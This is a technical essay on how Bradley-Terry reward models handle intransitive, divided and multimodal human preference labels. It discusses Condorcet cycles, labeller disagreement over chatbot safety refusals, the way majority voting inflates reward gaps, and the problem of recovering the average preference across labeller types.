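The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If three labellers rank three responses abc, bca and cab, from best to worst, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

Every response wins half of its comparisons, so BT training gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true win rate around the cycle is 67%. Multiplying the odds around the cycle gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, where BT requires 1. The model still passes a pooled calibration check if the dataset lists the two responses in each pair in random order, because the first one then wins half the time overall, as predicted.

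One label per pair would barely expose the problem. If a labeller were chosen at random for each pair, a third of such triangles would form cycles, compared with at most a quarter under BT. Telling those rates apart reliably would take around 200 triangles. If the same labeller judged all three pairs, there would be no cycles.

Two-thirds is also the largest majority a symmetrical cycle can have when every labeller is consistent. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a", so the shares of consistent labellers who agree with each statement add up to at most 2. In Condorcet's case they add up to exactly 2. If 80% of labellers agreed with each statement, the total would be 2.4, and some of those answers could not have come from consistent rankings.

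The table shows the results of the tests for six sets of true shares. The last column uses the limit of 2 in both directions around the triangle, which is a complete test for three responses.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | Majorities in order? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | BT? | Possible mix of consistent rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
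| 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 92% | 57% | 69% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | No | Yes, at the limit |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes (a ties with c) | No | No | No |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | No | No | No | No |

### Noise, inconsistency or pooling

Labels can appear to violate the Bradley-Terry model because there are too few of them, because individual labellers contradict themselves, or because the data pools labellers who are each consistent but disagree with one another. The appropriate response depends on the cause. More labels reduce sampling noise, but if pooling has produced a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, more labels only make the cycle clearer.

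Pooling even two groups can create a cycle that neither group has. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is easy to apply to labellers. In one group, 90% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 90% prefer a to c, so the majority order is abc. In an equally large group, the corresponding shares are 20%, 90% and 0%, so the order is bca. Averaging the groups gives 55% for a over b, 75% for b over c and 45% for a over c, so the pooled majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

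Pooling people's choices can also hide inconsistency. If each person's choices fit a mix of consistent rankings, the average always fits too, but the average may also fit when the individual choices don't. A good fit to pooled labels is therefore poor evidence that each person's choices fit.

A developer could separate the causes of a cycle by having the same labellers judge all three pairs separately, not as a ranked list, and then judge some of the pairs again. If each labeller is consistent but the pooled labels still cycle, the cause is disagreement between labellers. If one person's answers cycle, the repeats help to show whether that person wavers or contradicts themselves in the same way each time.

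### What is known about people

Jahan and colleagues counted cycles for three model judges but give no corresponding rate for the human labelers, so the long-answer dataset doesn't show how often people's preferences are intransitive.

The classic experiments used gambles. Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences* is the usual starting point, and Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) list the gambles in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. One set of five runs from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, and each step adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores small differences in chance will prefer each gamble to the next because its prize is bigger. The same person may notice the large difference in chance between the first and last gambles and choose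 the last, which completes a cycle. A labeller who compares chatbot answers by tone when they look about equally accurate, and by accuracy otherwise, could produce the same kind of cycle without any noise or disagreement.

Wasson and colleagues give a more favourable picture of human consistency, citing later studies that found human choice, and recently human moral judgement, to be transitive under suitable probabilistic models. Some of the team also worked on the studies they cite. Even if the findings are right, they only weakly support BT, because the suitable models include a mix of consistent rankings. Condorcet's three labellers fit such a mix, yet BT's prediction for every pair is off by 17 percentage points.

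There is also some evidence that pooled human votes mix different orderings. Chawla and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a public experiment in which people decided whom a runaway car should hit. They fitted a mixture of BT models, in which each vote comes from one of several sets of scores. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors sparing law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, over the first group. The remaining 15% follows a third ordering.

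That fit shows how a mixture would describe the votes, but it doesn't show that BT fails on them. Chawla and colleagues report their transitivity test and held-out predictions only for language models. The mixture also assigns orderings to votes rather than to voters, so it can't distinguish a population with separate camps from one whose members each waver between the same views.

None of these experiments used chatbot answers. They show that people's choices could violate BT in at least two ways, through shifts in one person's attention and through disagreement between people, but not how often either happens in the labels that train reward models.

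### What model judges do

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions, which would tire a person, so they can get much more detailed measurements from models. These measurements are directly relevant when a developer uses a model judge instead of people to supply preference labels.

On long answers, Jahan and colleagues found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They didn't compare these rates with a null model, and the right one depends on which triples are in the denominator. The test sets aside triples in which the first two choices don't form a chain, such as when b beats both a and c. If the rates exclude those triples, coin tosses would produce a cycle in half of the remaining triples, compared with a quarter of all triples, so the rates wouldn't be comparable with Jee and Shaw's.

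Position bias could also account for some of the cycles. A judge that always picks the answer on the left will produce a cycle when shown the pairs a–b, b–c and c–a, regardless of the answers' quality. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers' positions, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, the judges with more cycles, each lost nearly two points of accuracy, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

Chawla and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the transitivity test within each combination of prompt wording and order. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, US cities and radioactive isotopes, using four wordings and both orders. The average shortfall still exceeded that of its null model in every case. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. Both are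 statistically significant, but only the larger would matter for training a reward model.

Their explanation is that a language model contains several internally consistent orderings and draws on a different one from answer to answer. A mixture of up to five BT models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotopes. Results from Wasson and colleagues make that explanation less secure. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, and read off the probability each model gave to either answer instead of sampling answers, which removes sampling noise. The design produced 60 sets of choices among seven kinds of violation:

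- In 36 sets the majority choices formed a consistent order. The other 24 contained cycles that bad luck can't explain.
- In 8 sets the model also followed its order with at least 90% probability on every pair.
- In 13 sets the choices could have come from a mix of consistent rankings. In the other 47 they could not.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which covered six levels of severity and both presentation orders, and found that the averages for four of the five models were consistent with a mix of rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over prompt wordings and orders, so the pooling may explain some of its success. However, the two teams tested different models on different questions, and a direct comparison would require fitting the mixture to answers from a single wording and order.

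Intransitivity is far less common on other tasks. Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on Tversky's gambles and two newer sets. Violations of transitivity were rare and appeared only in the chat-tuned versions. The rate of intransitivity depends on the task and how the question is asked as much as on the judge.

The same tests can be used on people, but the rates found in language models don't carry over, because repeated answers from one model vary through random sampling, while labels on one pair usually vary because different people gave them. People also remember their earlier answers. Still, one finding from Chawla and colleagues is a useful warning for human data. They needed several orderings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, even though these have a correct order. Two of the orderings placed Denver third among the 50 cities, and the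 dominant one placed it 41st. Labels on a medical question could show the same pattern because labellers hold different values or because many of them are confused about one fact, and the choices alone wouldn't reveal which.

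## What happens when labellers disagree about what is safe?

When labellers split evenly over whether a chatbot should answer a risky question, the Bradley-Terry model scores the answer and the refusal equally, whatever the reason for the split. Developers also often train on majority votes, which make a split look more decisive than it is, and a reward model can't easily predict from the text which pairs divide people.

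### Three reasons for an even split

One prompt in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, asks the chatbot what it would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses. The other calls the question fascinating and engages with it. Suppose labellers split 50–50 over this pair. There are three possible reasons:

- Indifference: labellers don't mind whether a chatbot plays along with such a game, so they pick more or less at random.
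- Difficulty: labellers agree that a chatbot should help with fiction and shouldn't help with a real plot, but they can't tell whether this answer contains anything a plotter could use.
- Firm opposed views: half of them find it absurd to refuse a question about a game, and the other half think a chatbot should stay away from the subject.

A developer could tell these apart by asking for more than one forced choice. The table shows what one would expect to find.

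| Reason for the split | If labellers may declare a tie | If the same labeller judges the pair again | If an expert explains the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Most do | Often switches | Still no preference |
| Difficulty | Some do | Often switches | Most move to the same side |
| Firm opposed views | Almost nobody does | Rarely switches | The split remains |

An ordinary preference label records none of this, and the best-fitting reward gap is zero in every row. Zero is right if the labellers are indifferent. If the pair is hard to judge, one response may well be dangerous, and the gap is zero only because the labellers couldn't tell which. If labellers hold opposed views, either response will upset half of them, and someone has to decide what the chatbot should do. Real splits probably mix all three.

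### How often preferences diverge

Until recently, public preference datasets had one labeller per pair or published only the combined label, so outside researchers could not study the disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels for two existing datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each judged by four labellers, who could call either response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five labellers, who scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* counts a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement.

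A pair counts as diverging if labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them declared ties or had only slight preferences. This definition covers 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It excludes much of the disagreement that comes from indifference, but it can't distinguish pairs that were hard to judge from pairs on which labellers held firmly opposed views.

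To find the causes of disagreement, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three team members then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the category shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
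| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses are rare in both datasets. In MultiPref, labellers disagreed four times as often about how to refuse as about whether to refuse. In one such case, the prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. The first response states that any group can experience both privilege and oppression, and the second apologises and rejects the premise. Labellers disagreed about this pair even though neither response gives the user what they asked for.

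The HelpSteer2 sample has no disagreements of this type. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which may explain the difference. The share of safety disputes in a dataset therefore largely reflects where its prompts came from, and not necessarily how much people disagree about safety.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not mistakes. The table supports them, with one reservation. They inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the labellers, and their own classifications agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. (Kappa is a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.)

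### What reward models predict on divided pairs

The same team trained two versions of a BT reward model on each dataset, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every labeller's choice as a separate example. They then measured the average probability, on held-out pairs, that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

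| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most labellers declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

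On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident on pairs where labellers disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, and slightly more confident where the disagreement was strongest. On HelpSteer2, they were 2 to 4 points less confident when labellers disagreed, a small drop in the right direction. Training a policy on these rewards would encourage it to take a side on a controversial question nearly as much as on a settled one.

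Two features of the measurement weaken this result. The measure can't fall below 50%, so any error in the scores pushes it up, even when a pair is truly tied. Labellers also may not split evenly on a diverging pair. If three of four MultiPref labellers prefer the same response, 75% would be a good prediction.

### How majority votes widen the gap

Suppose 60% of labellers would prefer the compliant response. If the developer trains on individual labels, the gap that reproduces this share is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Now suppose the developer asks five labellers about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice. The chance that at least three of the five prefer compliance is

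10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683,

and the gap that reproduces 68.3% is 0.77. Each panel produces only one label, so this gap emerges over many pairs that the network treats as alike.

| Labellers who prefer compliance | Gap from individual labels | Gap from majority of three | Gap from majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
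| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

Larger panels make the distortion worse. With 25 labellers, the majority prefers compliance 85% of the time and the gap rises to 1.70. So a developer who adds labellers and takes a majority vote gets a less accurate picture of how divided people are. A single label from a randomly chosen person is noisier, but over many pairs such labels give the right share. Majority voting preserves only an exact 50–50 split, because half of the panels then favour each side.

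### The formula, the votes or the data

Zhang and colleagues' results help separate these effects. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes gave its favoured response an average probability of 76%, but only 66% of individual labels agreed with it. For the model trained on all labels, both figures were 65%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 73% and 68% for the model trained on majority votes, and 69% and 68% for the model trained on all labels. The comparison is rough because ties may count differently in the two measures, but it suggests that most of the overconfidence comes from training on majority votes.

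Training on all labels corrects the average prediction but not the predictions for individual pairs. The MultiPref model predicted 67% on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, though it should have been much more certain, and 66% on diverging pairs. We would expect this if the network can't recognise which pairs are controversial and so pools them with the rest. The BT formula itself allows a network to predict 95% on one pair and 50% on the next.

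The BT formula itself forces a zero score gap on every evenly split pair, which Zhang and colleagues address with reward models that output a spread of scores. The formula also requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, although the resulting error can be small. Suppose 60% of labellers rank a full answer above a partial one and the partial one above a refusal, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. The fuller answer then wins 60% of the time in all three pairs. The best BT fit predicts 57% for the two neighbouring pairs and 63% for the full answer against the refusal, an error of 3 percentage points in each case. Using the majority vote of five labellers would raise each win rate by 8 points, to 68%.

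Even a correctly estimated reward gap can still cause harm, because later training can turn a 60–40 split between labellers into a policy that nearly always picks the same side.

### What repeated safety ratings show

Four labels per pair are too few to measure how labellers split. Better measurements exist for safety ratings, in which people judge one response at a time. If each labeller prefers a refusal to any answer they consider unsafe, and prefers the answer otherwise, the share who rate an answer unsafe equals the share who would prefer a refusal to it.

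In *DICES Dataset*, an early dataset of this type from Google, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A reward model trained on the crowd's majority would therefore learn to accept many responses that the experts rejected. These experts write the guidelines for safety raters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of knowing the rules.

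Labellers' backgrounds explain some of the disagreement, but apparently not much. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity rate 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. Overall reliability was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When a woman and a man rated how harmful they personally found the same image, the woman gave the higher score with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding figure was 0.57 for the largest ethnic difference, between Black and White raters, and 0.503 for Gen Z against Gen X. The team chose the images because they had divided trained raters, so the low reliability isn't typical of generated images, let alone of text.

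Such small differences suggest that if labellers split into opposed camps on a question, those camps rarely match a demographic group. Narrower groups do agree more among themselves. Black members of Gen Z, for example, agreed with each other 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the rules behind such differences by fitting a short list of rules to each demographic group's majority vote in the DICES ratings. One rule, "unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot kindly changes the subject", appeared for Millennials but not for older raters. It applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether they had seen Mount Everest. For most groups, the team found conversations that the group considered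 unsafe but the overall majority called safe, and a majority label would erase those objections. The team warns against reading these patterns as causal or as predictions about individuals.

### Where people draw the line

Many disagreements about safety are about degree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), labellers placed prompts in categories that ran from completely safe to completely harmful, and when two labellers disagreed, they usually picked neighbouring categories. Yet 27.5% of prompts received a different safe-or-harmful label when annotated again. Both findings can hold if many prompts lie near the border between safe and harmful, where a shift of one category changes the label.

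People also use rating scales differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, analysed the image ratings from the study by Rastogi and colleagues, along with ratings of toxic comments. They assume that each person's sense of severity rises with the true severity, but that the pattern varies from person to person. When the standard was the judgement of raters who followed strict guidelines, East Asian and Latinx groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, but their higher scores were the least reliable sign of greater severity. When the standard was the crowd's judgement, groups of Black raters matched it least well on both measures. Whether a group appears to respond correctly to severity therefore depends on whose judgement is the standard.

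Labellers' different thresholds for what is safe affect pairwise comparisons when one of the responses is a refusal, because each labeller then has to decide whether the other response is acceptable at all. When both responses are answers and labellers compare only how harmful they are, the comparison doesn't depend on the thresholds, so labellers with different thresholds can still agree.

### Why a veto is not one more quality

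Many people treat serious harm as a veto. They would reject an answer that explains how to hurt someone, however clear, polite and well organised it is. Helpfulness can even count against such an answer, since clearer instructions for causing harm are worse. With an additive score, however, enough helpfulness can outweigh the harm. Suppose a response earns its helpfulness in points and loses 3 points if it is harmful, while a refusal earns 0. A harmful answer with a helpfulness of 2 loses to the refusal, but one with a helpfulness of 5 beats it.

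The BT model requires only one score per response, so the reward doesn't have to be additive in this way. A network could score every harmful answer below every refusal. That would represent the veto of a single labeller, or of many who agree on which answers are harmful.

Problems arise when labellers have different thresholds for what is safe. For example, they might compare pairs drawn from a full answer to a borderline request, a cautious answer that leaves out the riskiest details, and a refusal. Each labeller rejects a response that crosses their own threshold in favour of one that doesn't. If both responses in a pair are acceptable to them, they prefer the more helpful one, and if neither is, they prefer the less harmful one.

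- 40% accept both answers and rank them full, cautious, refusal.
- 30% accept only the cautious answer and rank them cautious, refusal, full.
- 30% accept neither and rank them refusal, cautious, full.

| Pair | Labellers who prefer the first response | BT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious against refusal | 70% | 63% |
| Refusal against full | 60% | 53% |
| Cautious against full | 60% | 67% |

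Each labeller's preferences are consistent, and the majority preferences rank the cautious answer first and the full answer last. But the shares violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 70% of labellers to prefer the cautious answer to the full one. The Bradley-Terry model still produces a sensible ranking here, so only its fitted probabilities are inaccurate.

In other cases the ranking depends on whether the developer included refusals among the responses. If a is a full answer, b a safe alternative and c a flat refusal in the earlier example with two camps, BT training favours the safe alternative, which many developers would welcome, but only if labellers also compare the refusal.

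Pooling also counts a labeller's objection as one vote rather than a veto. If 20% of labellers consider an answer dangerous and 80% like it, the BT model scores it 1.39 points above the refusal. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing if any user thinks the model should. A developer who wants that policy needs to know whether anybody objects, which an average win rate doesn't show. The DICES team let a single "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations make a labeller's overall rating "unsafe", but used the majority of those ratings for the comparison with the experts.

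A strict veto across labellers would also block harmless responses, because people make mistakes. If each person wrongly flags a harmless response 5% of the time, a panel of five will flag it 23% of the time, and a panel of 104 almost always. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as a fifth of the panel, and choosing the threshold is again a decision about whose objections count.

There is little direct evidence on whether people's safety judgements follow vetoes or sums. Oesterling and colleagues compared two ways of predicting safe-or-unsafe labels. One added up weights for worrying features, and the other labelled a text unsafe if any single rule applied. Accuracy was similar, at 73–90% for the sums and 71–91% for the rules. Most of the labels came from language models, and neither method allowed any feature to make a text safer, so the comparison doesn't show whether helpfulness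 can compensate for harm.

### The case for better guidelines

Some researchers would attribute much of this disagreement to bad labelling, and some evidence supports them. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral students in computer science labelled responses and agreed closely. Fewer than 1% of cases were ambiguous, and the students settled those by discussion. Their agreement shows that safety labels can be consistent, though two people with the same training don't represent the range of users.

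The DICES ratings also contain plain mistakes. Labellers were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was fine. Clearer instructions and better checks should remove such errors, and it would be wrong to keep them as a valuable minority view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

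Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy. Some labellers thought a chatbot had failed to respond properly to a harmful remark if it changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts marked such replies as safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them. A developer can add a rule so that the labels agree in these cases, but users may still disagree. Oesterling and colleagues point out that writing such a rule often means choosing between people's values.

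Experts can disagree too. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight mental-health experts rate possible answers to questions about triage and documentation, such as whether to admit a patient against their will. Agreement ranged from slightly below chance to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The team wrote the questions to have several plausible answers, so these scores don't estimate how often clinicians disagree. The researchers treat most of the variation as legitimate, with some experts stricter and others more lenient, and fit a Bradley-Terry model with two extra parameters for each expert.

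Replacing people with a single model judge would also make the labels consistent, but not neutral. Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge pairs of compliant and refusing responses on which people had disagreed. It chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and otherwise declared a tie. The labels also depend on which judge is used. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), two pairings of automated safety judges reached kappas of only 0.47 and 0.48, although the average trends were similar. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of their five language models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses they labelled.

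Mishra and colleagues distinguish between crowd raters, who indicate what a population thinks, and trained raters, who prescribe what is safe according to guidelines. If a developer wants a chatbot to follow a fixed policy, trained raters' labels are the right ones, and a BT model can easily fit their near-unanimous choices. But the reward gap then mostly measures how reliably labellers apply the rules. If they make mistakes on 2% of comparisons, a refusal will score about 3.9 points above both a mildly rude answer that breaks the policy and instructions for making a poison.

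## What happens when quality has several peaks or depends on the prompt?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I improve my pitch?" An answer about breath control is excellent for a singer and useless for a founder about to meet investors. If many people rated it from 0 to 5, most ratings would fall near 0 or 5. This distribution is multimodal, meaning it has more than one separate peak. The peaks can come from different readings of the prompt, as here, or from different kinds of user, as when a doctor and a patient read the same account of a scan. Unlike in a dispute over safety, ratings can split this way even if nobody finds the answer objectionable, because it is more useful to some people than to others.

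A BT reward model must still give each answer one score. That score can be misleading even when the model reproduces every choice probability exactly.

### Pooling two kinds of labeller

Suppose every labeller follows the BT model. Half of them see a reward gap of 3 between responses a and b and another gap of 3 between b and c, while the other half can't tell the responses apart and guess. The pooled share for each pair is the average of the two groups' choice probabilities.

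| Pair | Half who see the gaps | Half who guess | Pooled labels | Best BT fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| b against c | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| a against c | 99.8% | 50% | 74.9% | 80.5% |

Because odds multiply along a chain, BT requires a to beat c 87.6% of the time. But the guessers choose c half the time however good a is, so a's pooled share can't exceed 75%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that a single BT model can't represent a mixture of BT models, except for some special mixtures.

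This misfit is fairly harmless because the best fit still ranks the responses correctly, although it puts neighbouring responses only 0.71 apart, less than half the average gap of 1.5. A link function that levels off at 25% and 75% would fit the labels exactly, since the two groups never rank two responses in opposite orders.

### A perfect fit that misleads

Suppose one group scores a, b and c as 5, 3 and 0, and an equally large group scores them as 0, 3 and 5. The average score is 3 for b and 2.5 for each of the others, so b leads by 0.5.

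In the pooled labels, a and c split 50–50, and b beats each of them 53.6% of the time. BT can fit these three shares exactly by giving a and c equal scores and b a score 0.14 higher. The model would therefore pass every test in the earlier section on checking it, but the 0.14 gap is still less than a third of the average advantage.

The shrinkage occurs because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow. Between a and b, one group prefers b by 3 points and the other prefers a by 2. The 3-point preference moves the first group's choices 45 percentage points away from an even split, only 7 more than the 38 points produced by the second group's 2-point preference.

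BT can also get the order wrong. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. One type scores short, medium and long summaries as 0, 1 and 4, another as 4, 1 and 0, and the last as 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. But in pooled labels the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so BT scores it 0.013 higher than them even though its average is 0.33 lower. This fit is also exact. Shirali and colleagues call the effect mediocrity promotion. A developer might reasonably prefer a summary that nobody hates, but the labels don't show whether anyone has made that choice.

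Survey data give a rough idea of how often real populations divide in ways that matter here. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from surveys by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center and inferred scores for each answer option from how different groups had replied. For 306 questions, about 20%, the Borda ranking depended on how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 the top option changed. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next vehicle. With even sampling, the Borda count put the third of four options first, although Republicans, Democrats and the remaining respondents all ranked it second or third. The average score put "not at all likely" first. Because these are survey answers with inferred scores, the 20% is weak evidence of how often the problem affects chatbot responses.

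### What anonymous labels reveal about types

A developer who knew each labeller's type could fit a separate model to each type. But preference data are usually anonymous, and even with unlimited single anonymous labels, a developer can learn only the share of labellers who prefer one response to the other in each pair.

Pairwise win rates aren't enough to recover the types of labeller. If half the labellers rank three responses abc and half rank them cba, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them bac and half cab. Yet b is everyone's second choice in the first population, while in the second population it is the first choice of half the labellers and the last choice of the rest.

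An earlier example showed that comparisons can't recover the average score when labellers always choose the response they score higher, and the same is true under BT. Suppose three-quarters of labellers choose b over a 65% of the time and the remaining quarter choose it 5% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, and b's average score is 0.27 below a's. If a and b swap roles, the share is still 50%, but b's average is now 0.27 above a's. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof to BT labellers. Shirali and colleagues prove the same impossibility for any continuous link function, as long as there are at least two responses and two types. They also show that anonymous labels don't allow a consistent estimate of how much the reward gap varies between types. This result covers M-estimators, which choose their parameters by minimising a loss summed over the data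 and include nearly all reward-model training.

Raheja and Pochhi report a broader claim from work on DPO with hidden types, that pairwise preferences can't identify the types at all and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. They state no limit on the number of types or responses, and the claim probably needs one. With three responses, pooled labels give three shares, one for each pair, which is too few to determine the five unknowns in a mixture of two BT types. Those unknowns are two free scores for each type and the relative size of the groups. With five responses, there are ten shares and nine unknowns, so counting no longer rules out recovering the types, though it doesn't prove that a developer could. Shirali and colleagues likewise allow that extra assumptions might make types identifiable from anonymous data.

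A ranking ties several choices to one person, so rankings would distinguish the two populations above. Recording when two separate labels come from the same labeller provides some of the same information and is easy for a developer to do.

Shirali and colleagues show how to use linked labels to estimate the variation between types:

1. Train a model on linked labels to predict the chance that one person makes both of two given choices.
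2. Use it to predict how often one person would choose b over a twice, if asked about the same pair twice.
3. Subtract the square of the overall share who choose b. If everybody had the same choice probability the result would be zero, so what remains is the variance of that probability between types.
4. Divide by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap, which converts a variance in probabilities into a variance in gaps.

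In the example with guessers, a labeller asked twice would choose a over b both times 57.9% of the time, compared with 52.7% if all labellers were alike. Using the true average gap of 1.5 in the last step gives an estimated variance of 2.30, close to the true 2.25. The conversion is much less accurate when groups have opposite preferences. If one group prefers a by 2 and the other prefers b by 3, the estimated variance is 3.1, but the true variance is 6.25. The method also assumes that a person's two choices are independent once their type is known, which fails if people remember their first answer.

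### Learning the average when types are known

Shirali and colleagues found a way to learn the average score exactly when a developer can get a label from every type on every pair. The method uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

Under BT, the log odds that a given type chooses b over a equal that type's gap. If the types choose independently, the odds that they all choose b, against all choosing a, are the product of the separate odds, so the log odds are the sum of the gaps. Dividing the log odds among unanimous pairs by the number of types therefore gives the average gap.

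In the example where one group's scores are 5, 3, 0 and the other's are 0, 3, 5, both groups choose b over a 11.4% of the time and both choose a 4.2% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, and half its natural logarithm is 0.5, which is b's true average advantage. Ordinary BT training estimated this advantage as 0.14.

The drawback is that 84% of the labels on that pair go unused. With ten types who each split evenly, all ten would agree only 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, must ignore every pair with a disagreement if it is to converge on the right policy. This can be avoided by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabeling the data, which uses all the labels but requires enough of them from each type.

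They tested the unanimity method by relabelling the HH-RLHF dataset with three invented user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model agreed with the average score on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. The figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%. They redrew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels that would otherwise be discarded. The test also relied on users being sorted into three types, which real users are not.

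Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the right target. Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of each type's scores, so adding a constant to all of one type's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. But that shift can change the answer given by a rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off type". They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores avoid this problem, and equal weight per person is the natural choice. However, the scores are measured in log odds, so people who judge carefully have larger gaps between their scores than people who care just as much but judge sloppily. The careful judges therefore have more influence on the average. The guessers in the first example may care a great deal about quality, but their comparisons can't show it.

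### What the reward model can tell apart

The text may contain some of the context that separates the peaks. If the person asking about pitch mentioned a choir two messages earlier, a good enough network can treat this as a different prompt from one about investors, and score the singing answer high and the investor answer low. Whether it does depends on what its internal representation can distinguish.

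Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the avoidable part of the BT loss exactly into two terms. The embedding loss measures the loss from the network treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining choice probabilities are from any that a single score could produce.

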